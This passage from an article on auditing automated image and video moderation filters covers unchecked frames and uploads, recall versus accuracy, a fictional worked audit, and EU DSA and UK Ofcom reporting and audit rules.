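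Both figures will look alarmingly low for ordinary video. A filter that checks one frame per second of a video with 30 frames per second covers 3.3% of the frames, although neighbouring frames are usually almost identical. The longest gap between checks is more informative here, because the filter is certain to sample any segment that lasts at least that long. Sound needs a separate figure, because a classifier that receives no audio covers none of the soundtrack, however many frames it checks.

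The *uninspected share* is the number of uploads that the platform published without any check, divided by all uploads. The auditor should report partly inspected uploads separately, or a platform could check the first frame of every upload and report an uninspected share of zero. Weighting the figure by views also helps, because one unchecked picture that a million people saw matters more than a thousand that nobody opened.

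None of these figures account for detail lost in shrinking or for a changed background. A frame counts as inspected even if the classifier received it as an unreadable thumbnail, so the auditor also needs a measure based on what people can make out.

### Measuring disagreement

*Disagreement* is the share of files on which people shown the rendered experience and people shown the effective view reach different majority verdicts. If people object only to the rendered experience, the pipeline has probably lost something harmful. If they object only to the effective view, as they might with the artist's invisible sketch, the filter will likely block the file wrongly.

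People also disagree when they look at the same thing, so the auditor needs a third group who, like the first, see the rendered file. Suppose the group shown the effective view disagrees with the first group on 24 of 300 files (8%), and the third group disagrees with the first on 9 (3%). Preprocessing then accounts for roughly 5 percentage points of the disagreement.

Even if an audit of 300 files found no disagreements, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 1%. On a platform with a million uploads a day, that would be 10,000 files a day.

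In the shuffle test, the share of votes to block the harmful clips was about 61 percentage points lower when people saw one frame than when they saw the full video, and about 11 points lower when they saw eight stills in order. Those clips had all got past a filter, so the difference on ordinary uploads would be much smaller.

For this test, an auditor can use the stand-in rule and ask people whether each file contains a teapot. To estimate how often harmful content is missing from what the filter inspects, the platform's trained reviewers could take a sample of real uploads and judge both the version the filter inspects and the version people see. Those uploads may be private or distressing, so the platform should limit who sees them and delete the saved copies afterwards.

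Testing a classifier on a standard collection of still pictures measures how well it judges the pictures that reach it, but a high score can't replace any of these measures because the test leaves out the other stages of the pipeline. Every test picture goes straight to the classifier, so the uninspected share is zero by design. The labels usually describe the same still picture that the classifier receives, not an animation or a page in dark mode, so the test can't measure disagreement either.

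### A fictional audit

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 uploads to a small picture-sharing site. The site checks the first frame of each animation and publishes oversized files without checking them.

| Type of upload | Uploads | Pictures displayed | Pictures inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stills | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Animations with 40 frames | 80 | 3,200 | 80 |
| Oversized stills | 20 | 20 | 0 |
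| Total | 1,000 | 4,120 | 980 |

The filter does not inspect 2% of uploads at all, and it inspects another 8% only partly. It inspects 80 of the animations' 3,200 frames, or 2.5%. Across all uploads, it inspects 980 of 4,120 pictures, or about 24%.

The site's owner objects that the filter was 98% accurate on the 980 pictures it inspected, but a filter that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. Twenty of the pictures, all stills, were harmful. The filter caught 16 of these, missed four and flagged 16 harmless pictures, so it made 20 mistakes. A filter that flagged nothing would also have made 20, by missing every harmful picture.

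The auditor then looks at the complete uploads and finds ten animations with harm in their later frames and two harmful oversized pictures. The classifier was right that the first frames of those animations were harmless, so its accuracy is still 98%, and would be even if all 80 animations turned harmful after the first frame. The filter's *recall*, the share of harmful items that it catches, falls from 80% (16 out of 20) for the pictures it inspected to 50% (16 out of 32) for the uploads people saw.

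The figures also show that the owner should fix the oversized pictures first, since making smaller copies of them would add only 20 checks and give the filter a chance to catch two more harmful uploads. Checking every frame of the animations would add 3,120 checks and give it a chance to catch ten more. Checking ten evenly spaced frames per animation would add only 720 checks and would include at least one frame from any harmful segment of four frames or longer. Which option is better for animations depends on how short the harmful segments are and what each check costs.

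A small random sample could have missed all this, because among 100 uploads from this site the auditor would expect only eight animations, one of them harmful, and two oversized pictures. Sampling each type of upload separately and then weighting the results by how common each type is works better.

### Inside access and outside testing

Many outsiders can test a moderation service only by sending it material and reading the answers, usually through an API (the interface that lets one program use another). *Watching the Watchers* (2024) audited four major cloud services for fairness this way, and it gives advice on choosing samples with little money and no help from the provider. *Lost in Moderation* also edited texts slightly, in ways that should not have changed the verdict. According to Subasi and Chudziak, it found that services flagged too much content about some groups, including Black,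 Jewish and Muslim people, and too little about others.

Both audits tested text, but the method also works for pictures. An auditor can save one picture in two formats, or store one copy upright and another sideways with a tag that rotates it for display. People see the same picture, so a different verdict suggests that preprocessing caused the change. For animations, the auditor can place a frame showing a teapot in the middle and also submit that frame on its own as a control. If the service recognises the teapot only in the still, it probably skipped the frame in the animation.

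The table compares what an auditor can learn from inside the pipeline and through a provider's API.

| Question | Access to the pipeline | Testing through an API |
|---|---|---|
| What did the classifier receive? | Saved inputs show it directly | The auditor has to infer it from the answers |
| What happens after an error? | The platform's code and logs show it | The auditor sees only the error message |
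| How many real uploads went unchecked? | The auditor can count them | The auditor can't find out |
| Which stage caused a changed verdict? | The auditor can change each stage separately | The auditor can change only the settings on offer |
| What do viewers see? | The auditor can record it in the platform's apps | The API doesn't display anything to viewers |

An API test can also miss gaps in the customer's own code, because it examines only the provider's service. For example, a platform might shrink every picture to a thumbnail before sending it to a service that accepts much larger images. The service would pass the test, but the platform's filter would still miss small text.

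Posting test files on the platform would test that code too, but the results are harder to interpret. The tester learns only whether a post stays up, which may also depend on the account's history or reports from other users. The tester also can't add a stand-in rule, so a harmless test post would normally stay up whether the filter inspected all of it or none.

If a test used harmful material instead, other users could come across it, and a human moderator might have to look at it. Some material is illegal to possess or share, even for research. A service's terms may also forbid automated testing, and in many countries getting around technical access controls without permission is a crime. These laws differ, so an outsider should get written permission, or at least legal advice, before probing a live service.

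A reconstruction avoids much of this. Cao, Guo and colleagues worked this way and released none of the harmful prompts or clips, but their results may not apply to any particular company. Anyone who finds a gap in a live service should tell the operator first and allow time for a fix. A public report can then explain what kind of content the filter missed without giving the settings that would help someone exploit the gap.

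### The EU's reporting rules

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires most platforms to report on their automated moderation. Under Article 15, the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the software. Small companies are generally exempt.

In *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia criticise the term "accuracy" as vague. Harmful content is rare, so a filter can be right most of the time while catching very little of it. The law also doesn't specify a test collection or who decides which answers are correct.

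The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made the duty more specific. Platforms have had to use its report templates since July 2025. They must report accuracy, recall and *precision* (the share of flagged items that broke a rule) for each moderation system, and describe how they calculated the figures and what input they used.

The instructions call for all three figures "for automatically removed content". This makes sense for precision, because a platform can review what it removed and count the mistakes. Recall also requires an estimate of the harmful content that the platform did not remove, and the instructions don't specify whether that estimate should include files the filter never inspected. In the fictional audit, the site could report a recall of 80% if it excludes those files or 50% if it includes them.

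*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the new format from eight large platforms, covering the second half of 2025. The table shows some of the figures the platforms reported.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
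| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

If YouTube calculated all three figures for users' content on the same items, about 1.1% of those items were harmful, and a filter that flagged nothing would have had almost exactly the same accuracy. The automated system may have missed nearly all the harmful content, or YouTube may have counted harmful content that the system was never meant to remove. The three figures don't show which is true, or whether any of the missed items were in skipped frames or unchecked files.

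The DSA Transparency Database, a second source of public data, can't fill this gap because platforms submit a record only when they restrict something. The eight platforms submitted about 630 million records in those six months, but a harmful file that a platform publishes unchecked and never restricts has no entry.

The database is still useful for checking the reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for actions that YouTube took on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding advertisements. They found about 170,000 in the database and almost 30 million in the company's report. Such a large difference between two counts of the same actions gives an auditor good reason to examine the underlying logs.

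Another part of the template comes closer to measuring what filters miss. Platforms must report how much illegal or forbidden content people see, for example as a share of all views. If reviewers watch a random sample of posts in full, as the app displays them, this figure includes harm in skipped frames and oversized files. But it combines every kind of failure in one number, so a platform couldn't use it to tell whether the classifier was weak or the filter never received the file.

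### Audits under EU law

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives these auditors access that outside testers lack. The platform must let them use its data, computer systems and test environments, and must help them get information held by its contractors. An auditor could therefore trace a picture from the platform into a moderation service it buys from another company.

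The regulation's introduction says that audits of algorithms should include tests, for example to reproduce a platform's accuracy figures independently. Possible methods include simulated environments, live systems and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). The passage applies to auditors under contract with the platform and gives no one else a right to test it.

Two provisions of the regulation could bring preprocessing gaps into such an audit. The first requires the auditor to assess whether information the platform has to publish contains a material error or omission that could make it misleading. An auditor could reasonably argue that a recall figure is misleading if it leaves out thousands of unchecked files and the platform doesn't disclose this. The second counts an omission in a test environment as a misstatement. If the platform's test environment accepts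 only ready-made stills, the auditor should ask for one that includes the upload limits and the choice of frames.

However, the regulation leaves the methods largely to the auditor and doesn't mention frame coverage or unchecked uploads. An auditor could test a classifier carefully on stills and never examine the rest of the pipeline. The platform must publish the audit report, but readers would need to check the methods to learn whether the auditor tested complete uploads.

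An operator that wants to run its own test before the legal audit would be safer hiring a different firm for each. The regulation's introduction treats tests of moderation systems for a platform's internal use as non-audit services, which can compromise an auditor's independence.

EU law doesn't directly require platforms to disclose what their filters did not inspect, whether in Article 15, the audit rules, or the template's instructions on automated moderation. A platform can still disclose this voluntarily in the template's space for contextual information, next to the accuracy figures. The share of uploads published without a check and the share of displayed frames that the filter inspected would be a good start.

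### The UK's codes

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend safety measures to online services. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November on additional safety measures expands these codes, but the changes still have to go through Parliament. Among other measures, Ofcom recommends that certain services detect terrorism content with *hash matching*, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known material.

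Ofcom's overview of the decisions lists technologies to use and sanctions to apply to users. It doesn't mention a duty to record or report what a detection tool failed to inspect. An overview leaves out detail, so the full codes may contain such a requirement, but the omission suggests that Ofcom did not treat the question as a priority.

Under a separate power, Ofcom can require a service to use accredited technology to detect terrorism content or child sexual abuse material. Under Ofcom's plan for implementing the Act, the government must first approve minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom or a body it appoints must then set up a process to accredit tools that meet them. Ofcom advised the government on these standards in May 2026. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom supported accreditation based on audits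 and rejected mandatory independent testing.

How much such an audit can reveal about preprocessing depends on the evidence it requires. A developer could show that a tool is accurate on complete, readable pictures, and a platform could then connect it to a pipeline that skips frames or shrinks them too far. Accrediting the tool alone would not detect this, so someone would also have to test it after installation, with the platform's settings.

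Ofcom plans to consult next spring on using proactive technology against a broader range of harms. The consultation would be a good opportunity to ask services to record how much of each upload their filters inspect.
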